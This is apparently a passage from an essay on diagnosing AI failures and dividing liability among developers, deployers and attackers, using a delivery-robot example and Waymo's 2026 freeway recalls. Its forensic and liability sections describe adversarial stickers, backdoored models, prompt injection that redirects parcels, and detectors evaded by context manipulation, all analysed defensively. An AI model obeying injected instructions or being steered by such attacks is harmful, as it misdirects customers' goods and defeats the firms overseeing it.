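But a model can still work well when the index is large. November is dark every year, and the robot may cope well in the dark. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports results for eight tasks in which a model fills in fields of business records. It measures input drift on a scale from 0 to 1, as the average gap between the old and new distributions of each feature. Three of the tasks had the same drift score, 0.86. On one of them, accuracy was 8.7 points lower on the later data than on the validation data. On the other two it was 13.1 and 63.4 points higher, which can happen when the most common answers make up more of the new data. A deployer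 who stopped the system whenever drift reached 0.86 would have been right on only one of these three tasks.

The opposite mistake, missing a real change, is more dangerous. An index calculated for one feature at a time can miss a change in how features combine. For example, half of the pictures might still be dark and half might still show wet ground, but all the wet ones might now be dark. Pure concept drift does not change the inputs. If the city decides that robots must give way at crossings where they used to have priority, the cameras record the same scenes and every index stays at zero, so the courier firm would learn of the change from the council's announcement rather than from its monitoring.

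This kind of knowledge often explains an alarm as well. Hodge and colleagues mention an autonomous car that takes a tunnel under a river because the bridge on its planned route has closed. A developer who receives only the camera data sees a sudden run of dark pictures, which an operator who knows about the closure does not need to investigate.

### Tracing a fall in accuracy

Suppose a hospital's image-reading model has become 14 percentage points less accurate since the hospital merged with another. The merger changed two things, the mix of patients and the scanner. Tests show that the new patient mix alone would have lowered accuracy by 6 points and the new scanner alone by 4. The remaining 4 points arise only from the combination, perhaps because the new patients are frailer and move more, and the new scanner blurs movement.

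One way to divide the 14 points is to test the causes one at a time. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) proposes this for lenders. It tests first whether a changed mix of borrowers explains the fall in a credit model's performance, and then whether covariate shift does. Whatever remains counts as decay of the model itself. The method is easy to follow and audit, but the result can depend on the order of the tests. The hospital would attribute 6 points to the patients and 8 to the scanner if it started with the patients, but 10 to the patients and 4 to the scanner if it started with the scanner.

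The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the gains of cooperation, removes this dependence by averaging over every order:

$$\text{patients} = \frac{6 + (14-4)}{2} = 8 \qquad\qquad \text{scanner} = \frac{4 + (14-6)}{2} = 6$$

When there are two causes, each is assigned its separate effect plus half of the joint effect. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) applies this idea to shifts in general, including the shift between hospitals in tumour slides. Its method starts from a causal graph, which shows which variables influence which others, and divides the change in performance among the parts that changed. The analyst has to know the graph and observe every variable in it. If a hospital doesn't record which technician took each scan, it can't use the method to trace a failure to a new technician.

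The 6 and the 4 are the hardest numbers to get. To measure the effect of the scanner alone, the hospital has to find patients scanned on the new machine who resemble its former patients, and someone has to run the model on their scans. If the developer has since updated the model, the test also requires the old version. The hospital has the scans and the developer has the old version, so they have to do the analysis together.

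Some shifts are hard even to define. Measuring concept drift, for example, means comparing the old and new answers to the same inputs. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) points out that the usual measure is ill-defined when some inputs occur in only one of the two datasets. If the training data contains no snowy crossings, there is no old answer to compare with. The paper defines a substitute that still works in this case, and gives a way to estimate both covariate shift and concept drift from samples.

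A single total can also hide who is affected. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) first tests whether any sufficiently large subgroup has suffered a big loss in performance, then looks for a change in particular variables that could explain it. The second step flags an explanation as potentially important when the data fails to rule it out, so a hospital with few cases may get a long list of possible explanations.

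### The algorithm and its data

The developer of a failed model may blame the firm that supplied the training data, and that firm may answer that a better algorithm would have coped with it. Yona, Ghorbani and Zou (2021), in *Who's responsible?*, propose a way to divide the credit or blame, which they call Extended Shapley and first published in 2019. It compares the developer's algorithm $A$ with a baseline $B$, such as a standard method that anyone could have used. Let $N$ be the set of $n$ training examples, and let $v_A(S)$ be the performance of $A$ after training on a subset $S$. The algorithm's share is

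$$\varphi_A = \sum_{S\subseteq N}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|)!}{(n+1)!}\,\big[v_A(S)-v_B(S)\big]$$

The algorithm and the baseline are both trained on a random subset of the training examples, whose size is first picked at random between zero and $n$. The algorithm's share is the average difference in performance over such draws, and the rest of $v_A(N)$ goes to the training examples. Yona and colleagues prove that only this rule meets five conditions, one of which is that a developer whose algorithm copies the baseline gets nothing.

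In the distribution shift experiment, one group of examples has the wrong labels in training but the right ones in the test. The baseline separates the two categories with a single straight line, so it can't fit the wrong labels and scores 100% on the test. The developer's algorithm can use two lines, so it fits the wrong labels and scores 80%. Comparing the final scores attributes the whole 20-point loss to the algorithm, even though the loss would not have happened with correct labels. Extended Shapley attributes less than the full 20 points to the algorithm, and the reduction grows with the fraction of mislabelled examples.

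The arithmetic is short if the dataset counts as a single contributor. Without data, both algorithms score zero by definition, so

$$\varphi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}(0-0)+\tfrac{1}{2}(0.8-1.0) = -0.1$$

The data gets the remaining 0.9, so each falls 10 points short of what it would have received in a perfect result with the baseline. The real calculation treats every example as a separate contributor and generally gives a different split.

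How Extended Shapley divides responsibility depends heavily on the choice of baseline. In another experiment, a model that classified faces by gender was 22.9 percentage points more accurate for white men than for Black women. Extended Shapley attributed 22.1 of those points to the algorithm and less than one to the unbalanced training data. But the baseline was a hypothetical, perfectly even-handed algorithm, which could give every face the same answer. This baseline favors the data supplier over the developer, and Yona and colleagues acknowledge that it treats equal accuracy as desirable regardless of overall accuracy.

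The averaging over subsets can also give positive credit to an algorithm that does worse when trained on the full data. In a test on predicting ovarian cancer, the baseline was right 71.9% of the time and the rival algorithm 69.0%, but the rival received positive credit because it did better with less data. That credit may help an engineer choose an algorithm, but it has little bearing on a patient whom the finished model misdiagnosed, because nobody used the models trained on less data.

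### Why a share of the cause is not a share of the fault

In the merged hospital, the new patients account for 8 of the 14 lost points and the new scanner for the other 6, but this split doesn't show who was at fault. The patients did nothing wrong, and the scanner's share would be the same whether the developer had warned that it had tested only one type of scanner or the hospital had asked about the new one and received a careless assurance.

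These methods also divide the loss only among the causes the analyst lists, which are normally things that changed. If the hospital never checked the model after the merger, that omission may be the most blameworthy part of the case, but the methods assign it none of the 14 points.

The shares also depend on how the analyst groups the causes. Suppose the new scanner's hardware and its software settings do harm only in combination. If the analyst lists them as two causes instead of one, the patients' share falls from 8 points to 7.3 and the scanner's combined share rises from 6 to 6.7, although nothing in the hospital has changed. Parties to a dispute would therefore have good reason to argue about how the causes are listed.

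The 14 points are an average over many patients. If accuracy fell from 90% to 76%, the model now makes 24 mistakes per 100 patients, up from 10 before the merger. If the merger added mistakes and prevented none, the chance that it caused a particular patient's misdiagnosis is 14 in 24, or 58%. The shares are most useful for deciding what to repair first. Anyone using them to divide compensation still has to show what each party should have done.

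### Telling an attack from an ordinary error

In *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues (2018) complained that developers weren't building machine learning systems with forensics in mind. They asked for attack alerts, suitable logs, and plans for responding to incidents and recovering from them. They also described how a mixed supply chain hides the cause of a failure. For example, a drone maker might take a model from academic researchers, convert it to different software and run it on a commercial cloud. If the drone then injures someone, it is hard to tell which component failed. Jankov and Piernot's list of missing records suggests that many companies still haven't followed the advice on logs, though EU law now requires logging for some systems.

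In the sticker version of the robot's accident, an investigator would want to replay the event, which requires the original camera frames, the exact model version and its settings, the model's output for the sign in each frame, and the attendant's commands. The compressed video from the attendant's screen may not be enough, because compression can remove a faint pattern that caused the model's error.

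If the model misreads the sign again in the replay, a temporary hardware fault becomes less likely. The investigator can then edit the stickers out of the frames. If the model now reads the sign correctly, the stickers caused the error, but whoever put them there may only have been advertising a band. To test whether the stickers were arranged to fool the model, the investigator could paste similar ones onto the sign in 1,000 random arrangements. If only two of these cause a misreading, the arrangement on the street looks deliberate.

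That inference is weaker than it seems, because investigators look only at the signs where something went wrong. At a rate of two in a thousand, a fleet that passes 5,000 signs with stickers should meet about ten that fool it by accident. Investigators would need other evidence of tampering, such as the same pattern on several signs or footage of somebody rehearsing at the crossing. The distribution of failures across the fleet is easier to check. Snow or a bad update affects many robots within hours, whereas a doctored sign affects only the robots that pass it.

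The investigator also needs records from before the robot's release to find a backdoor, including a digital fingerprint of the model file the supplier delivered and the history of its training data. Running the same frames through an unrelated model can help, since a backdoor's trigger should fool only the tampered model. But some ordinary adversarial examples also fool only one model, so this test isn't conclusive.

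For a language model that reads delivery notes, the equivalent of the camera frames is the full text the model received and every action it took. If the agent has a memory, the log should also record what entered the memory and where it came from. A firm that deletes its logs after 30 days can't trace an injected instruction that takes effect 60 days after it arrives.

Storing every recording is expensive, and a robot's camera films people who never agreed to it. The robot could instead hold only the last few minutes of data and save them when it brakes hard, hits something or receives a stop command, though this would miss mistakes that nobody noticed at the time. The firm holding the log may also have something to hide. To make later edits detectable, the robot could immediately send a cryptographic fingerprint of each saved recording to another party.

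### Stopping and repairing

The courier firm can stop the robots within minutes, even if it doesn't know why they are failing. Only the developer can retrain the model, and retraining may cause new failures.

*TRACE* (2026) examines how retraining a model on new data affects its error rate on the old data. This error rate can move unpredictably even if only the inputs have changed. Suppose a winter update cuts the robot's error rate on snowy crossings from 20% to 5% but raises it on dry ones from 1% to 1.5%. In a month when a tenth of the crossings are snowy, the total error rate falls from 2.9% to about 1.9%, so the update looks like an improvement. But in July, when there is no snow, the robots make 50% more mistakes than they did the summer before.

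Measuring such a change is simple if the developer reruns the old tests before releasing the update. *TRACE* tries to explain the change by combining the difference between the two models and the size of the shift into a score that could be used to block a risky release. On artificial data and image benchmarks, the score correlated strongly with the actual loss. The developer would still have to decide what score is high enough to block a release. A customer in a city without snow also has good reason to refuse the winter update, and the developer would then have to maintain two versions.

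### Waymo's closed freeway lanes

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, develops its driving system and operates the cars itself, so it faces almost none of the information gap described above. Its 2026 trouble with construction zones therefore shows what a single firm can achieve when it has nearly all the evidence and control.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describes Waymo cars driving into construction zones and the company's initial response. On 11 April one car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone, and on 19 April five more did the same. Waymo's safety committee began reviewing the events the next day and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how the cars learned of and responded to closures. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between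 cones into lanes with active construction. The committee met the following day and restricted freeway driving again.

Waymo traced the May failures to two causes. The system sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone, and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. A monitor that only compares new pictures with old ones could easily miss the second cause, because it isn't a failure of recognition.

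The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. New software was ready on 16 June, cars returned to the freeways from 25 June, and by 29 June Waymo had installed the software on every car capable of driverless operation. It improved recognition of construction zones, changed the priorities and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo owns all the vehicles, so it had no customers to notify. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* observes that there were also no other owners who might neglect the update.

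The problem came back, and Waymo's next recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that three cars entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. A day later, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. The department said the cars had repeatedly entered construction zones despite earlier corrective actions, according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets.

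Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, each covering what appears to be its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerned cars that didn't respond properly to police directing traffic by hand, and Waymo had finished updating the software on 6 November. The other concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo had no finished remedy for it. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

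Before the November incidents, the safety engineer Phil Koopman had argued in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that construction zones were the third problem Waymo had tried to fix too quickly. Waymo's school bus fix gives his argument some support. In September 2025, Waymo's own monitoring detected a car moving off before a school bus had retracted its stop arm, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, and Waymo updated its software late that year. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update.

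Waymo's June repair was incomplete. The company had 13 listed events in April and May, and another 11 in October and early November. The repair may have helped, but nobody outside the company can tell whether the rate fell without knowing how many times its cars passed a closure in each period. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". If closures are rare and each is laid out differently, a fix that works on the recorded cases may still fail on the next one, and even a fleet of thousands collects examples slowly.

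Restricting where the cars drove was faster and more dependable than repairing the software. After a car without passengers encountered a flooded road on 20 April 2026, Waymo changed its operations the same day, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*. In November, Waymo again restricted where the cars drove, keeping them off freeways as an interim remedy. Waymo could apply both measures immediately because it is the deployer.

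### When the work is split between firms

The delivery robot's developer has to rely on other companies for much of this. Suppose ten courier firms in ten cities each see one robot enter a crossing wrongly in the same month. Each firm thinks it was bad luck. The developer would see a pattern if all ten reported it, but a firm that expects a lawsuit may prefer to say nothing. By contrast, Waymo's committee could review all six Phoenix events together because they came from Waymo's own fleet.

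If the fault is in a supplier's vision model, the developer has to persuade the supplier to investigate. The supplier will ask for the frames, which belong to the courier firm and show its customers' streets. Once a new version exists, the developer has to test it in the robot, and each courier firm has to install it. Until a firm is told about the problem, it may keep running robots that the developer already suspects are faulty.

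A split chain has one advantage over Waymo's arrangement, which is that an independent deployer can test the developer's product and publish what it finds, as the Michigan researchers did with the sepsis model. But the researchers couldn't repair the model, and many organisations were still using the first version years after Epic had released the second.

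## On what principles should the loss be divided?

A common answer in law and economics is that the loss should fall on the least-cost avoider, the party that could have prevented the harm most cheaply. A party that expects to pay for accidents will spend money to prevent them as long as prevention costs less than the accidents would. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes this principle from the economist Steven Shavell's work on accident law. It adds that when several parties can each reduce the harm, any that face no liability will invest too little in safety.

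Placing the whole loss on one party works when that party's care makes the other's unnecessary. Either the developer or the courier firm could connect the robots to a weather service that keeps them indoors when it snows, and a second connection would add nothing. Buiten, de Streel and Peitz (2022), in *The Law and Economics of AI Liability*, call this substitute care and contrast it with complementary care, where the risk falls only if everyone takes care. A self-driving car, for example, needs both reliable sensors and working software. Most precautions for a delivery robot lie between the two, because each party's care makes the other's less valuable but still useful.

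### A worked example

Suppose a robot has a 5% chance each year of causing an accident that costs €1,000. The developer can cut the chance to 1% by spending €10 on winter testing, and the courier firm can cut it to 3% by spending €5 on better routes. If both act, the chance falls to 0.2%.

| Who takes care | Spending on care | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | €0 | €50 | €50 |
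| Developer only | €10 | €10 | €20 |
| Courier firm only | €5 | €30 | €35 |
| Both | €15 | €2 | €17 |

It isn't obvious which firm is the least-cost avoider. The courier firm's precaution is cheaper, but the developer's prevents more harm, and each prevents €4 of expected loss per euro when taken alone. If only one firm could be made responsible, it should be the developer, because the total expected cost of precaution and remaining loss would be €20 rather than €35. But once the developer has acted, the courier firm's €5 precaution still prevents another €8 of loss, so the cheapest outcome is for both to act.

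If the developer alone must pay for accidents, the courier firm has no reason to spend its €5, and the total stays at €20. Splitting the loss equally doesn't help. If the developer takes care, the courier firm's half of the expected loss is €5. Spending €5 would reduce that half to €1 but bring the firm's total to €6, so it still has no reason to spend the money.

More generally, let $s$ be the developer's share of the loss. For both firms to act, each must save money by acting when the other does:

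$$10 + 2s < 30s \qquad\text{and}\qquad 5 + 2(1-s) < 10(1-s)$$

The first condition requires $s$ to be above 35.7% and the second, below 37.5%. A fixed split therefore works only if the legislature sets $s$ within a range less than two percentage points wide. Any split in that range also gives the courier firm the larger share, although the developer's precaution prevents more harm. Buiten and colleagues show that when firms can spend any amount on care, equal shares lead both to spend too little, because each pays the full cost of its own care but gets only half the saving.

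The next table compares seven rules, assuming that the court can tell who took care and that the firms make no private deal about precautions.

| Rule | Who takes care | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| The victim bears the loss | Nobody | €50 |
| The developer always pays | Developer | €20 |
| The courier firm always pays | Courier firm | €35 |
| Each firm pays half | Developer | €20 |
| Careless firms pay, and the victim bears the loss if both were careful | Both | €17 |
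| The developer pays unless the courier firm was careless, in which case the courier firm pays | Both | €17 |
| Each firm pays the full loss | Both | €17 |

If only careless firms pay, a courier firm that skips its €5 precaution faces an expected bill of €10, and a developer that skips its €10 precaution faces one of €30. Both firms therefore take their precautions, but a pedestrian injured in an accident that still happens gets nothing. Strict liability for the developer, with a defence if the courier firm was careless, keeps these incentives and also compensates the pedestrian. If comparative fault replaces that all-or-nothing defence, a careless courier firm has to bear more than half of the loss for taking the precaution to be cheaper than skipping it.

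If each firm pays in full, together they pay €2,000 for a loss of €1,000. Buiten and colleagues suggest charging each careless firm only for the extra risk it created. A careless courier firm raises the chance of an accident from 0.2% to 1%, so it would owe four fifths of the loss, or €800. Its expected bill is then €8, which still exceeds the €5 cost of care. But the court would have to know both probabilities, and both may be unknown for a new robot in a new city.

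Joint and several liability doesn't change these incentives if both firms are solvent, because they settle up between themselves afterwards.

### The liability matrix

*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer et al., 2023) proposes a rule that sorts cases by the source of the problem with the data and by how the system is deployed. A court can apply it without estimating any probabilities.

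Exogenous problems arise independently of what the provider or users do. They include concept drift, privacy laws that make data unavailable, and the "cold start" problem, when no relevant data exists yet. Endogenous problems come from people's strategic behaviour, such as gaming a model, contaminating its data or attacking it. Kretschmer and colleagues also count as endogenous the neglect of data by firms that face little competition. Some systems need little updating after deployment, while others are continually changed by their developers using new data and user feedback.

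| Source of the problem | Deployed once | Continuously updated |
|---|---|---|
| Outside change (exogenous) | Developer | Developer |
| Strategic behaviour (endogenous) | Deployer | Developer and deployer jointly |

Their example of a system deployed once is a camera that reads licence plates at a parking garage. If a country changes the layout of its plates, the developer has to supply an updated system. If a driver gets in with a fake plate, the garage operator bears the loss. Their example of a continuously updated system is Microsoft's Bing AI. The developer is responsible for poor performance in a language with little training text, while the developer and the deployer are both responsible if someone injects biased data.

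Kretschmer and colleagues favour joint liability for such attacks because the firm that deals with the user may have neither the knowledge nor the power to correct the model. The developer can't retrain the model for every complaint, so the two firms have to work together on faster fixes. Joint liability would also stop developers from using contracts to shift the duty to correct unlawful results onto deployers or users.

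Under the matrix, the developer pays when snow hides the road markings from the robot. That is sensible if the developer sold the robot for winter use. But if the manual ruled out snow and the courier firm sent its robots out anyway, making the developer pay gives the firm no reason to keep them inside when it snows.

In the sticker version, the courier firm pays under the matrix if the robot's model never changes. The garage example makes this look fairer than it is. In the garage, the camera reads the characters on a fake plate correctly, and the operator can catch the cheat by checking tickets. The stickers are more like a pattern that makes the camera misread a genuine plate, which is a weakness only the developer can repair. The courier firm can't guard every sign in the city, but it can avoid crossings where a misread sign would be dangerous.

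### Prompt injection as a test of the matrix

Suppose the courier firm reads customers' delivery notes with a language model that never changes after purchase. Someone writes a note that redirects other people's parcels. This is manipulation of a system deployed once, so under the matrix the courier firm pays for the whole loss.

But the weakness is in the model, so the courier firm can't fix it by being more careful with its settings. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that the defences tested so far only partly reduce the risk.

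The danger still depends on what the courier firm lets the model do, since a model that only summarises notes can do much less damage than one that can change addresses. Only the firm knows which customer may redirect which parcel, and detecting an attack can require such knowledge. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) argues that whether a request is legitimate depends on its context, so a search for hidden instructions misses many attacks. When attackers manipulated the context instead of using typical attack phrases, detectors performed close to chance, with areas under the curve between 0.43 and 0.59.

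Both firms should therefore answer for prompt injection, even if nobody ever updates the model. Responsibility should depend on who controls the model and who controls its permissions, rather than on how often the developer updates the system, which is a poor guide to who can prevent an attack. The developer would answer for a model that is easier to hijack than its documentation suggests, and the courier firm would answer for giving the model permissions it didn't need. If the developer sells a complete agent whose permissions the firm can't change, the developer should answer for those too.

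### Strict liability for the developer

The case for making the developer pay without proof of carelessness rests mainly on control and information. Buiten and colleagues observe that AI shifts control from users to producers, so accidents depend less on how careful an individual user is. Strict liability also spares the court from deciding how much testing was enough. Suppose a developer can choose the probability $p$ of an accident that costs $X$, and reaching that probability costs $C(p)$. Under strict liability the developer looks for the $p$ that minimises

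$$pX + C(p)$$

Now take an ideal fault-based rule, under which the developer pays only for risk above the efficient level $p^*$. The developer then minimises

$$(p-p^*)X + C(p)$$

The two expressions differ by $p^*X$, which the developer can't influence, so both rules lead to the same level of care. In an example from Buiten and colleagues, the actual risk of a €1 million loss is 5% and the efficient risk is 1%. If the loss occurred, the firm would pay €1 million under strict liability and €800,000 under the fault-based rule, provided the court could work out both percentages. Strict liability doesn't require the court to do this, so they prefer it where failures are rare and affect many people at once, as might happen if snow caused failures across a whole fleet.

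Strict liability also helps victims, because they don't have to reconstruct what went wrong inside the model. *Acting with AI* (2026) generally favours examining how a person and an AI system worked together, but accepts that strict liability serves victims better when evidence of this is unavailable. It also reports the legal scholar David Vladeck's view that strict liability may be the only stable way to allocate losses from advanced AI.

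In the worked example, the courier firm stops taking care, which is the main weakness of the simplest version of strict liability, the one without a defence. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, would therefore reduce the developer's liability in proportion to the deployer's own responsibility, and would expect more care from deployers the more the developer has told them. Developers would then have a good reason to write warnings such as "Not tested with snow on the ground", because they could owe less after a snow accident. This approach is more convincing than the simplest version, though it brings back some of the questions about fault that strict liability was meant to avoid.

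The effect on innovation is harder to judge. A developer who pays for all the harm but can't charge for all the benefits may build too little. If delivery robots replace vans and make streets safer, for example, most people who benefit will never buy one. Buiten and colleagues add that a start-up may go bankrupt after one large claim, and that investors who foresee this may not fund it. Kretschmer and colleagues expect a heavy burden on developers to favour large firms and to steer work towards uses with little liability. But liability can also encourage innovation by giving firms a reason to invent safer designs and buyers a reason to trust them. Neither group measures which effect is larger for AI, so a general claim that liability reduces or promotes innovation has little support.

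Open models, which anyone can download and adapt, are a difficult case for developer liability. The publisher may earn nothing from them and can't stop a courier firm from using one in a robot. Kretschmer and colleagues would put liability first on the deployer who adapts the model, partly because open communities have often been good at finding and fixing flaws. But the poisoning experiments showed that a deployer can't easily find a hidden backdoor. It would be reasonable to spare the publisher from strict liability for every later use but hold it responsible for concealing known flaws or the sources of the model's training data.

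### When developer liability keeps a useful system off the market

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025), a University of Barcelona working paper, uses a mathematical model to compare holding the developer liable with holding liable the operator who relies on the AI. The operator can play safe and gain nothing, or take an action worth $V$. With probability $q$, conditions are bad and the action causes harm $H$ to other people and a reputational loss $d$ to the operator. The AI advises whether to act. Its advice is reliable with probability $p$ and otherwise no better than a coin toss. The operator can pay $k$ to check the advice, which detects unreliable advice with probability $m$.

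The developer can pay to raise $p$ above the level that the general state of technology provides, but buyers can't see whether she has. The results depend on this assumption. When the operator is liable, he checks the advice whenever checking is worth its cost, but the developer doesn't improve the system because she can't charge for accuracy that buyers can't see. When the developer is liable, she has a reason to invest, but the operator may stop checking because he no longer pays for the harm.

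De Chiara and colleagues draw one of their charts with $V=4$, $d=4$, $H=20$, $q=0.3$, $m=0.8$ and $k=0.2$. If the technology starts at $p=0.2$, its advice is right 60% of the time. Under operator liability, the operator uses the system and checks every recommendation to act, and the expected net gain is about 0.20. Under developer liability, the operator follows every such recommendation without checking. Even after the developer makes the investment that suits her best, the expected net loss is about 0.12, so she keeps a useful product off the market.

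With these numbers, the ranking reverses once the starting value of $p$ passes about 0.65. Checking then adds less than before, and the developer's investment is worth more. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that the best rule can change as a technology matures, with operator liability sometimes better at an intermediate stage and developer liability better later.

They also claim that developer liability can put off an operator who worries about his reputation, because he expects that he won't check answers and fears the consequences. This second argument fails because, at the same price and accuracy, an operator free of liability could check exactly as before and be no worse off. The conditions in their proof require a check to expose more than 100% of unreliable answers.

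The first argument still holds, but it comes from a model with a single developer, in which everyone can afford to pay for the harm. It shows that developer liability can reduce useful adoption, but not how often it does.

### Liability for the deployer

The courier firm decides where and when the robots run, makes money from each trip, and can stop the fleet within minutes. The pedestrian can probably read the firm's name on the side of the robot. Making the firm pay encourages it to watch the weather, choose safe routes and hire enough attendants. In the Barcelona model, operator liability always leads to the right amount of checking for a given accuracy.

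But the courier firm can't repair the model and may not be able to judge it. A small firm that buys ten robots has no test track and little bargaining power. If it pays for every accident, the developer loses money only when enough customers notice the failures and go elsewhere. Epic's first sepsis model stayed in use at many organisations for years after the Michigan results, which suggests that customers can be slow to notice and leave.

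This objection would be weaker if buyers could see how accurate a system is. De Chiara and colleagues find that operator liability gives the best overall result in that case, because the developer can charge more for a better product. Independent test results could therefore make it more reasonable to put losses on deployers. Until such results are common for a type of system, deployer liability alone gives the developer too little reason to improve the system.

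### Sharing the loss by fault

Neither the developer nor the deployer has full control, so it seems fair for each to pay according to what it did wrong. Miriam Buiten makes this argument in a work that *Governing AI Agents* (2025) cites. Dividing the loss by fault can also distinguish the courier firm that ignored a snow warning from the one that never received it, which the liability matrix can't do. In the worked example, dividing by fault leads both firms to take care.

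That result depended on the court knowing what each firm had done and should have done. Real courts often lack this evidence, since companies may not have kept the logs or the old model. The division by percentages is also less exact than it looks, because juries may choose a percentage partly for its consequences. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) cites a study by Best and Donohue, which found that American juries were less likely to put more than half of the fault on a victim in places where doing so would leave the victim with nothing.

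*Governing AI Agents* considers holding an agent built for a particular field to a higher standard of care than a general-purpose agent doing the same job. A large developer might then avoid building the specialised agent, even if it would be safer. A court could prevent this by judging both agents by the task they were sold for.

### Compensation funds

A fund could pay the pedestrian without anyone having to prove fault, find an attacker or trace the error to a supplier. There is also a fairness argument that if the public benefits from a new technology that will injure some people however careful everyone is, the public should help to compensate them. Herbosch argues this for part of the loss, and suggests insurance schemes or government subsidies alongside strict liability.

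In the worked example, if a fund charged flat contributions, neither firm would take precautions, because doing so would not lower its contribution, and the total cost would return to €50. Contributions that rise with a firm's accident record would restore some of the incentive. Buiten and colleagues describe a pool into which a firm pays when it has more accidents than an efficient firm would have. This could suit large fleets with many small accidents, but a start-up with ten robots could have a good or bad record by chance. A fund is easier to defend as a backstop for cases where the attacker is unknown or the developer is bankrupt than as a replacement for liability.

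### The responsibility gap

All of these proposals assume that it is fair to make someone pay. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias questions this assumption for machines that learn. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer transfers control to the operator by providing a manual that states what the machine will do. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible.

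A learning machine breaks this arrangement because it changes its own rules as it runs. Matthias imagines a robot dog that learns that galloping saves battery power, and then runs into a small child. The manufacturer didn't program the gallop, and the parents didn't choose it. He concludes that in such cases "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to be justly held responsible, and calls this the responsibility gap.

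The robot dog keeps learning in the family's flat, but the delivery robot's model may stay fixed after release, in which case its developer can test the exact model that will be on the street. More importantly, the developer can reduce the risk without predicting a particular accident, for example by limiting the robot's speed. Matthias himself accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning machine without properly disclosing its dangers, which already closes much of the responsibility gap.

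*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) argues that AI need not create a responsibility gap, and that such a gap would not necessarily be a problem. It also argues that if it is often impossible to say what a system will decide, its developers have a duty to think even harder about what could go wrong. Other replies focus on different kinds of responsibility. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) describes John Danaher's concern with gaps in punishment, Daniel Tigard's forward-looking responsibility to put things right, and Trystan Goetze's idea that people can take responsibility for a system because they are morally entangled with it.

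*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests finding ways to hold either the AI itself or an associated party, such as its owner, accountable. Holding the robot accountable would do little for the pedestrian unless somebody had given the robot money to pay compensation, and a developer could use the robot's accountability to avoid its own. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* adds that there is no point in blaming something that blame can't affect.

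*The Start Button Problem* (2025) finds no consensus among philosophers on any of the proposed solutions, but courts and legislatures don't have to wait for one. Matthias mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, but a person can owe compensation without deserving blame. He describes how society already uses taxes and insurance to spread losses that are nobody's fault. If nobody was at fault for the snow accident, that is a reason not to punish the developer, but it doesn't justify leaving the pedestrian with the medical bills.

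### The problem of many hands

The responsibility gap differs from the problem of many hands, in which several people are responsible but it is hard to say how much each is. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* illustrates the second problem with the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 and killed nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, somebody else had failed to check them, and the designers had made several poor choices.

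The problem of many hands is one of four barriers to accountability that Helen Nissenbaum described in 1996. The others are treating software bugs as unavoidable, blaming the computer, and owning software while disclaiming liability for it. Cooper and colleagues argue that machine learning heightens all four. One partial remedy they point to is designating a single accountable party, such as the one with the money or the one best able to explain what happened.

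Joint and several liability does something similar for the pedestrian. It is unfair to the firm that pays if it can't recover the others' shares, perhaps because a supplier holds the evidence or has gone bankrupt. But the pedestrian is even less able to investigate the supplier, and never chose to do business with any of the firms.

### How far should an attacker's guilt excuse the others?

In the sticker version, whoever doctored the sign to fool the robot is the most blameworthy person, but that doesn't necessarily reduce what the developer and the courier firm owe. A bank that leaves its vault open can't excuse itself by blaming the thief. Likewise, if a careful developer would have planned for such tampering, the developer should have guarded against it.

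Dividing the loss by moral guilt would also weaken the firms' incentives. Suppose every accident in the worked example were an attack, and a court put 90% of the fault on attackers who were never found, leaving the firms to pay only 10%. If neither firm took any care, they could expect to pay €5 between them. The developer wouldn't spend €10 to avoid part of that bill, and the courier firm wouldn't spend €5 on a precaution that would save at most €2. A pedestrian with a loss of €50,000 would collect €5,000.

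An attack can still be so unusual that a careful firm should not be blamed for it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) considers a developer who argues that a user broke the chain of causation by jailbreaking its model. The developer would have to identify the user, prove that the jailbreak happened and possibly show that it had sufficient safeguards. The defence would cover only sophisticated attacks, because otherwise a developer could benefit from weak security.

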